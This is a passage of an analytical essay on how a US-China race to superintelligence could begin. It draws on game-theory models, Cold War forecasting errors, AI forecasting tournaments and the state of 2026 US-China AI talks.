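The belief that starts a race may be false. Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance that China has a secret programme to build superintelligence, and then learn that Beijing has moved many AI chips to a guarded site. Suppose also that they would receive such a report 80% of the time if China were racing, and 30% of the time if it weren't, since governments guard data centres for many reasons. They should then raise their estimate to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.27), or 23%. China is still probably not racing, but the report is enough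 to make them race if their threshold for racing is 17%. If the threshold is 50%, they would need three independent reports of the same quality.

These percentages are not estimates of what real governments think, and the threshold depends on how far apart the scores are. But for any scores in this order, officials who see more benefit in winning alone will race on weaker evidence.

Political rhetoric can make a race more likely. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An American official who believed this would place more value on winning alone, and a Chinese official who heard it would think the US more likely to race.

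Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives officials a reason to rate winning alone lower. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but still couldn't impose the governments it wanted. If superintelligence brought a large advantage but not domination, the score for racing alone might be 2, which would raise the threshold to 67%.

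### Would governments really jump into a race?

In the game, each government chooses once, without seeing what the other does. Real governments can speed up a little, watch for a reaction and slow down again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this more realistic situation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They write about two profit-seeking companies, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

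Each company in their model chooses its speed at every moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk doesn't fall as the gap grows. What happens depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead:

- If the danger is low, racing is stable and lasting restraint isn't.
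- If the danger is high, restraint is stable and racing isn't.
- In between, both are stable. Two companies that expect each other to race will race, and two that expect restraint will hold back.

The results for high danger are somewhat reassuring, because rivals who care only about themselves can still hold back. But in the middle case, two rivals could suddenly stop holding back and start racing without any new technology, because each had changed its mind about the other.

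It isn't clear which case the two governments are in, and they may disagree about it, since Trump has dismissed the danger and *Qiushi* has warned of it. Governments also care about more than profits, so a state that fears conquest may accept a risk of disaster that a company would refuse. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which other writers have used to explain why officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

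People inside AI companies already reason this way. In September 2026, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that refusing to work hard would achieve nothing, because other companies' models would improve anyway. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates Liu's conclusion as "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu was writing about a job at a company, but an official could apply the same argument to a country.

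### When laboratories hide their best models

If companies stopped releasing their best models, rival governments would have to guess how good those models were. Guessing too low could make a government complacent. But national security officials may prefer to guess high, because they would be blamed more for missing a threat than for exaggerating one.

People in China experienced some of this with Mythos. In an essay translated by ChinaTalk, Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, argues that if the best models are no longer released, weaker laboratories will struggle even to learn how those models work. It also expects the leading companies to become more secretive to prevent leaks.

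Restraint is harder to maintain when progress is hidden. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company's rival sees each improvement only after a delay, when the company puts it to use. A company that secretly breaks an informal truce can then build a lead before its rival responds. The longer the delay, the more tempting this becomes. If each side knows the other is tempted, it has less reason to trust apparent calm.

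Secrecy could also keep a mistaken race going. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies rivals who can stop developing AI but can't start again. If each learns only slowly that the other has stopped, neither wants to stop first, and continuing until disaster strikes can be a stable outcome. The same happens if they trust each other too little. So even if American officials discovered that the guarded Chinese data centre was forecasting the weather, they might be unable to get out of the race they had started.

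However, Fudenberg and Koh find that greater openness can at first make an early stop harder. At intermediate levels of trust, when each side can learn about the other's decisions faster, each would rather wait and see whether the other stops.

### Does knowing more about a rival make racing safer?

The best-known argument that openness can be dangerous comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They found that AI developers who know more about their own and their rivals' abilities can take greater risks. Their result depends on these assumptions:

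- Several teams are already racing to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more ability matters compared with taking risks.
- Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.
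- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Every team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others do.

For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum ability | Teams know nobody's ability, even their own | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
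|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

If both teams know how capable each of them is, the leader can be careful and still win when its lead is large, but when its lead is small it cuts safety until the other team no longer gains by trying to overtake. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes big risks and a strong one is more careful, so the danger is high only if the winner happens to be weak.

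Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but governments can't choose it because they know a good deal about their own country's laboratories. The realistic comparison is between the last two columns, where the effect of learning about the rival depends on enmity. It raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the second row, where the teams are as hostile as the model allows, but lowers it from 56% to 42% in the third row, where they are less hostile.

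Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that learning about a rival can either reduce or increase competition. In their model of states competing over a dangerous military technology, states that discover they are far apart compete less.

Armstrong and colleagues study how recklessly teams behave in a race. Every team in their model is racing from the beginning and none can opt out, so the model provides little evidence about whether secrecy would start a race. Their table doesn't show that laboratories should hide their work to keep the peace, and they note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

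Secrecy probably has limits, because Anthropic and OpenAI make money by selling access to their models. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with added safeguards. Secrecy can also delay a two-sided race, since a government can't respond to a breakthrough it hasn't heard of. The most dangerous arrangement may be partial secrecy, where a company announces that it has something powerful but lets nobody in the rival country examine it, roughly as Anthropic did with Mythos.

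### A crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its own territory. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would make a war over Taiwan more likely. A confrontation over Taiwan could also start a race:

1. China blockades the island, or the two navies clash, and deliveries of chips stop.
2. Both governments treat the chips they already have as a strategic reserve and decide which laboratories may use them.
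3. They break off talks, and researchers stop travelling between the two countries. Each government now knows less about the other's AI.
4. Each takes the other's control over its laboratories as proof of a race to superintelligence.

The US government has already considered the second step. Its AI Action Plan proposed giving the Pentagon priority access to computing power in an emergency.

A crisis would also change the scores in the game, because being left behind is worse if the rival may soon be an enemy in war. If the score for being left behind falls from 0 to −3 and the other scores stay the same, a country that holds back when its rival races loses 4 points instead of 1, and the threshold for racing drops from 50% to 20%.

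A war over Taiwan might delay a race to superintelligence instead of starting one. Generals would want missiles, ships and drones that they could use that year, and an AI project that might produce results in three years would have to compete with these for money and electricity. Losing Taiwan's chip factories would also slow American AI laboratories. The two governments could take control of AI companies and use them to plan attacks and defend networks without pursuing superintelligence. American intelligence agencies don't think Chinese leaders plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, though a blockade or an accident at sea could still cause a crisis.

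### The theft of a leading model

A theft could alarm Washington, which might put its laboratories under military protection, and also encourage Beijing to start a national programme.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that must decide whether to use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. On this view, China's lag may be one of the things keeping it from using risky AI, and a successful theft could suddenly close the gap.

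People may behave less carefully than these calculations suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing exactly when the game would end. Players were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they fell behind. If governments behave the same way, China could take more risks before it caught up, and the United States might do so after a theft if it believed it had lost the lead. But the players had much less to lose than governments do, and they had no advisers to restrain them.

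The theft of an American model would start a two-sided race only if the Americans found out, because otherwise Washington would see no reason to respond. The thieves would also need enough chips and skill to run the model and improve it. Stealing something less valuable might not be enough. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. One security researcher warned that this would help adversaries copy America's advantage, but the files didn't include the trained model, and no race followed.

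So far the two governments have mostly answered each other's moves in technology with trade penalties. When the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a list of companies with military links, China put export controls on two American rare-earth firms. In July, after Moonshot released a model said to rival the best American ones, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against developers who had stolen intellectual property. China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" in response. The theft of a model might lead to more trade penalties, particularly if officials saw it as a valuable product. They would be more likely to start a crash programme if they thought the model could build its own successors.

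A government that feared it was about to lose might also attack its rival instead of racing. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over its AI research. They think war would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

### Which triggers need better AI?

| Trigger | Possible with the AI of December 2026? | What better AI would change |
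|---|---|---|
| A public demonstration | Yes, and Mythos was one | The rival might be unable to match it for years |
| A false report of a secret programme | Yes | Officials might act on weaker evidence |
| Laboratories hiding their best models | Yes | A hidden model could help build a much stronger one before anyone noticed |
| A Taiwan crisis | Yes | AI would matter more to the outcome of a war |
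| The theft of a leading model | Yes | The thief could use the model to speed up its own research |
| An unmistakable intelligence explosion | Not yet | AI would have to drive its own improvement with little human help |

Most of these triggers don't require a breakthrough. METR's findings at Anthropic make the last one easier to imagine, but an official who wanted to dismiss them still could.

An unmistakable intelligence explosion would be the most powerful trigger, because it would show both governments that superintelligence might be achievable and that they had little time to act. But it might come too late for a two-sided race if the leader pulled away before the other government could react. Triggers that are possible today would give both sides more time to join in, but are less likely to convince anyone that superintelligence is worth racing for.

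Two of these events together could start a race that neither would start alone. The American officials who began with a 50% threshold and a 10% suspicion of China wouldn't race just because a demonstration lowered their threshold to 17%, or just because a single ambiguous report raised their suspicion to 23%. If both happened in the same month, they would race, because their suspicion would then exceed their threshold.

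## Have forecasters been late before?

American forecasters have badly misjudged a rival's technology before, sometimes expecting it too late and sometimes too early. In August 1949, intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in about 1953, but the Soviet Union exploded one that month. Ten years later, the intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have at least 140 intercontinental missiles ready to fire by mid-1961, but the Soviets had only four.

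Forecasters aren't always late, so we can't correct their predictions of a US-China race just by making every date earlier. They can be wrong about when a technology will work, what a rival intends to do with it, or how their own government will react. Someone who expects a technology too late may also exaggerate the rival's plans, so correcting for one mistake can make another worse.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

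On 31 October 1946, American analysts made their first forecast of a Soviet bomb, in one paragraph of a paper about several weapons. They had very little evidence and expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how they refined this guess at the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). By July 1948, they gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible, which they called "remotely possible" in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum for President Harry Truman.

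On 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet atomic test, US intelligence analysts repeated their estimate that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in 1953. According to the National Security Archive, they repeated it again in September, three days before Truman announced the test. This refined estimate was off by almost four years, while their rough guess from 1946 was off by four months.

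The analysts relied too much on what they knew about uranium. The United States had nearly all the high-grade ore, and it and Britain had taken control of foreign supplies. The Soviets often had to use ore that was only 1–2% uranium. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment. Steury thinks the analysts probably moved their forecast later because they had faith in these controls.

They also used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the United States had built by December 1942. The Americans had needed two years and seven months to get from that reactor to a bomb, which made January 1950 the earliest date for a Soviet one. But the Soviets had help from spies, German scientists and published American research, and they already knew that a bomb would work.

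By 1947, the CIA had evidence that the forecast was wrong. A chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a factory there was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were large enough to produce 60 tons of uranium a month. Shipping papers showed some of the calcium going to a known uranium plant. The analysts decided that the Soviets couldn't have enough ore for such a large project, and kept their forecast.

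The CIA trusted its estimate of Soviet ore supplies over evidence of what the Soviets were doing. The Soviets really were short of good ore, as China is short of chips. Analysts who estimate how far China can get in AI from its chip supply could make the same mistake.

Analysts also paid little attention to the Soviet bomb. The CIA's analytical office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to it. (The 2026 threat assessment gave AI about one page.) The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written two months after the test, attributed the early explosion to the top priority Moscow had given the project.

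The analysts knew that the Soviets were trying to build a bomb, so their error was mainly about technology. On 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. The first forecast of a Soviet bomb had come more than three years before his announcement, so the test seems to have mattered much more than the warning.

### Sputnik

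The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The launch surprised the American public and press, but *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) shows that it didn't surprise President Dwight Eisenhower's administration. Officials knew that the Soviets were planning a satellite and had correctly forecast that they would probably get one into orbit by the end of 1957.

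The administration was less prepared for the reaction at home. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how Eisenhower reorganised the Pentagon after Sputnik, supported a law to train more scientists and engineers, and created two new agencies. One was NASA, the civilian space agency, which opened on 1 October 1958, just under a year after the launch. A good forecast had not been enough to make the government start this work before the Soviets reached orbit.

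The other agency was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), whose first job was partly to restrain the armed services by rejecting ideas like the Army's proposal for a moon base. The Army had argued that soldiers should always take the high ground. So even a frightened government may set up an agency to restrain its own enthusiasts, and outsiders who counted new agencies would overestimate how fast the government was moving.

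The programme to land people on the moon came much later, in May 1961, three and a half years after Sputnik. According to Roland and Shiman, President John F. Kennedy wanted a bold project to distract from the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and to restore the country's scientific reputation, which Soviet successes in space had damaged. His science adviser suggested removing the salt from seawater, but Kennedy chose the moon. A forecaster who knew everything about Soviet rockets still couldn't have predicted that date, because it depended partly on an unrelated failure in Cuba.

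### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviets announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile. That December, American intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash programme. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, dates the "missile gap" controversy from this estimate. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was building far more missiles than the United States.

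In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact. In August an outside panel was more sceptical. It had expected the Soviets to have carried out 30 to 40 test flights by then, but they had made only 25, so the panel concluded that they were working at a deliberate pace.

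The agencies then dropped the idea of a crash programme but still forecast far too many missiles. This table, based on Parkinson and Potter's figures, compares the forecasts from the winter of 1959–60 with the number of launchers that the Soviets turned out to have:

| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Forecast by the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
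| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The reasoning behind these numbers was careful. In the US Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), the agencies calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles by mid-1961 to do severe damage to American bomber bases and exposed missile sites. They judged that the Soviets could reach that number only through a crash programme, which would draw money from other priorities, provoke the Americans and still not bring decisive superiority. The agencies therefore rejected that possibility, but their forecast for mid-1961 was still 35 to 50 times too high.

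The Americans were right that the missile worked and that Soviet factories could build hundreds. But in about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few of these large, awkward missiles and wait for a smaller model. The Americans didn't know this, and their best evidence was that the Soviets kept testing the first missile, which made a large deployment seem likely. In early 1960 the CIA still hadn't identified any launch sites.

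By September 1961 the agencies had much better evidence, including the first positive identification of launch complexes. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), they cut their estimate of existing launchers to between 10 and 25 and predicted 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The actual number was 91. The Air Force's intelligence chief disagreed and predicted about 250, partly because he took aggressive Soviet foreign policy as a sign of a large missile force.

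Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for more missiles and missile submarines, expanding programmes that were already large. His request came three years and three months after the estimate that began the controversy. Six months later, the intelligence agencies found that the gap didn't exist, too late to affect his first defence budget.

The forecasters weren't the only cause. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) blames the impression that Soviet rocket and space successes from summer 1957 made on analysts, politicians and the public. The agency was defending its own record, but the Senate hearing on the estimate supports its point. In January 1960 Lyndon Johnson, who led the questioning, wanted to know why the agencies had changed how they measured the threat. The new defence secretary had said they now looked at what the Soviets intended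 to do instead of what they could do. The agencies were right to look at intentions, but to the senators the change looked like an excuse for a smaller number.

An analyst who knew that Beijing could give one laboratory half of China's AI chips might forecast a crash programme. The missile gap shows how wrong such a forecast can be if the rival's leaders choose not to do what they could.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

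In autumn 1981 the Japanese government unveiled the Fifth Generation, a project to build advanced computers and AI. At about the same time, Robert Kahn was asking for more money for American computer research. He ran the computing office at ARPA, by then renamed DARPA. Roland and Shiman recount how the two events became connected:

1. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, liked Kahn's idea. He and Kahn toured the country to find out who would support it. Some researchers were already alarmed about Japan, but companies were mostly unenthusiastic.
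2. In September 1982 Kahn proposed a six-year programme costing about $650 million to $730 million. He justified the cost by competition with Japan, which had already overtaken the United States in memory chips.
3. Cooper and Kahn went to Japan to see for themselves. They concluded that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper thought that Japan mainly wanted machines that could translate languages.
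4. They used the threat anyway. Cooper later said that he had done so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress.
5. President Ronald Reagan signed the law that approved the programme, called Strategic Computing, on 8 December 1983. Just over two years had passed since the Japanese announcement.

Congress was more worried than DARPA. When Cooper asked for $50 million to start the programme, a senior congressional aide urged him to spend substantially more. A 1983 book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take the lead in AI, an American invention. Japan's project also prompted research programmes in Europe and Britain, and a company-run one in the United States, according to *Project START*.

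Japan proved a weaker rival than Congress had feared. American experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1989) were still impressed by Japan's computers, but the project had by then moved away from AI. A June 1992 press report from Tokyo, reproduced by San José State University, described the project as "fizzling to a close" after ten years and $400 million. It had missed many of its goals, and the Japanese government was offering the project's software for free.

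Congress had misjudged Japan, and both governments had expected too much of AI. Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA's plan assumed, and one feared that the plan would waste a generation of bright young scientists. The programme had started by then, and it went on to cost about $1 billion.

An analyst who understood Japan perfectly might have failed to predict the American programme, because they would have concluded that the United States had no need to respond. Congress had watched Japanese companies take business from American carmakers and electronics firms, and was ready to believe the same would happen in computing. The people who knew better were seeking funding, much like the AI companies that have since cited China when they wanted money or lighter regulation.

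### How late have AI forecasters been?

Forecasting tournaments are better evidence of how often forecasters are late, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts predicted events in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known.

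The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to this and to the scores AI achieved on three other tests:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
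| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A general improvement in language models would raise all four scores, so the forecasters had one large surprise rather than four separate ones. Treating the outcomes as independent would therefore understate the chance of all four happening together, putting it at about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

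The same tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed 10,000. So the tournament doesn't support a general rule that forecasters expect new technology to arrive later than it does.

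Forecasters did better in a later survey, which asked how well AI would do on several tests by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast was about right on a research engineering test and a very hard mathematics test, and fairly close on two others. On a hacking test, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, partly because some participants hadn't extended the existing trend.

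The good result in mathematics partly reflects when people answered. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* compares forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The median forecast made before the announcement predicted a lower score for the end of 2025 than o3 had reached by the end of 2024. People who answered after the announcement adjusted quickly to the news and gave much higher numbers.

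Progress has since surprised a newer panel too. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. An OpenAI model had solved one by autumn 2026. If the experts had thought the breakthrough equally likely in each year, their forecast would have implied only about a 6% chance in the first year.

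### Forecasts that came too early

Some of the best-known predictions about AI erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of them, and five had come due by September 2026. Only the Olympiad gold medal arrived on time. These four didn't:

- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
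- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

The site chooses the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, so a success rate of one in five is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. A prediction can also miss its deadline narrowly. MiniMax was reporting a figure of 80% for its own new code by February 2026, so Amodei was much closer to being right than Hinton.

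Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Todd also found that the numbers in his March 2025 article, which many readers dismissed as hype, had been too low.

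On that record, the waits that company leaders predict should be multiplied by between one and three. This correction helps with a forecast about next year, but much less with longer forecasts. Applying it to Amodei's January 2025 forecast that AI would surpass almost everyone in 2026 or 2027 gives a range from 2026 to 2033. The true range could be even wider, because Todd's comparison covers only 18 months.

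We can't identify the most reliable long-range forecasters by checking who did best in the short run. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions scored so far had almost no correlation with their views on the risks of the coming century. The superforecasters may therefore be right about superintelligence even if they expected AI to progress more slowly in mathematics than it did.

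### What the record supports

| Case | Main error | Size and direction | From alarm to national programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Technology | Almost four years too late | Five months from the test to the hydrogen bomb decision; over three years from the first forecast |
| Sputnik | Own country's reaction | The launch date was about right | One year to NASA; three and a half to the moon programme |
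| Missile gap | Rival's intentions | 35 to 50 times too many missiles for mid-1961 | Three years and three months to Kennedy's expansion |
| Fifth Generation | Congress's view of the rival; both governments' view of AI | Too much expected of both | Just over two years |
| AI tests and competitions | Technology | Experts and superforecasters mostly too late; company leaders slightly too early | Not applicable |

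The AI results justify moving experts' and superforecasters' dates for AI somewhat earlier, though not by any fixed number of years. The evidence covers only a few years and mostly concerns tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. Company leaders' dates need to move later. Forecasters can also overcorrect, as *AI 2027* did when it moved its dates later and then earlier again within a year.

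The same correction doesn't apply to forecasts of what China will do. In both the missile gap and the Fifth Generation scares, Americans thought a rival was trying harder, or doing better, than it was. Someone who concluded from the Soviet bomb that Washington always underestimates its rivals would have overestimated the Soviet missile force even more. *AI 2027* made this kind of error when it depicted China's leaders committing to a national push in mid-2026.

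The American government's reactions are the most useful evidence about how a race might start. The government responded to visible events much faster than to estimates. Truman acted within months of the Soviet explosion, and NASA opened within a year of Sputnik. But in two of the four cases, the government acted on a threat that was exaggerated or didn't exist. A race between the United States and China could therefore begin before superintelligence is close and either side has good evidence that the other is racing.

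These cases are weaker evidence of how often forecasters are late. People remember them because they involved a shock or a serious mistake, and historians are much less likely to write about an alarm that came to nothing. All four cases are also American, although the Soviet bomb gives some evidence of how a rival reacts. Stalin decided to push for a bomb in 1945, the year the United States first used its own, and had one four years later.

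In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple method that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. On the public evidence, someone who predicted each year that the US and Chinese governments wouldn't start a race to superintelligence would have been right every time, but the same method would fail to predict the start of a race.

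## What could delay or prevent a race?

A race could also start much later than the early forecasts suggest, or not at all. American and Chinese officials are talking about AI, and some people who build the most advanced models want to slow down. Each country might also be able to sabotage the other's data centres, which could make a bid for superintelligence pointless. And China's government may want something other than superintelligence from AI.

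Some of these forces would postpone a race or make it less intense, but few would remove the motive, which is the belief that whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate the other side. In December 2026, Beijing's priorities were probably doing the most to prevent a two-sided race, and the diplomatic agreements were doing less than their names suggest.

### What the two governments have agreed

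American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Officials held the first session in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A collapse of the trade talks could therefore end the AI talks too.

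Later that month, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own version of what the two had agreed. The American version comes from The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
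| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Beijing's text uses "AI" throughout. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the new term. The dialogue between the two governments covers AI in general, so its American name doesn't show that they are negotiating about superintelligence.

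Neither text is binding. The two governments promised to talk, but ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that they didn't commit to slowing AI development. The White House didn't define what counts as an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. By mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

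The channel is meant for each government to warn the other about its own models. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank by accident, a quick warning could stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. But the channel would do little to correct a false belief that the rival has a secret programme, because it gives neither side a right to know what is happening inside a guarded data centre. It also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

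The two governments disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Kratsios's statement seems to rule out a world body that inspects laboratories, but it may leave room for a treaty between the United States and China, like the ones the United States signed with the Soviet Union. An agreement between those two countries would be enough to prevent this race.

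### From Washington to Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

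Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and reports of the meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention guardrails.

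According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. Promises like these restrict how armies use AI but not how powerful it becomes, so a government could keep them and still race to superintelligence.

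The United States and China kept competing during the talks. The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September Trump publicly rejected guardrails while his officials discussed them with China. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) quotes Bessent himself warning that month that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. An official who believes this still has a motive to race, even if the two leaders reach an agreement.

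Some supporters of the talks always had modest expectations. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker from unofficial US-China discussions described a dialogue based on mutual interest rather than trust. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for a modest exchange of technical advice that leaves out export controls and isn't meant to become an arms treaty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get used to talking before a crisis comes.

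That habit could postpone a race by making a false alarm less likely, and could make a race less dangerous if one began, but it wouldn't remove the motive to race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing for more than twenty years.

### Slowing down in the laboratories

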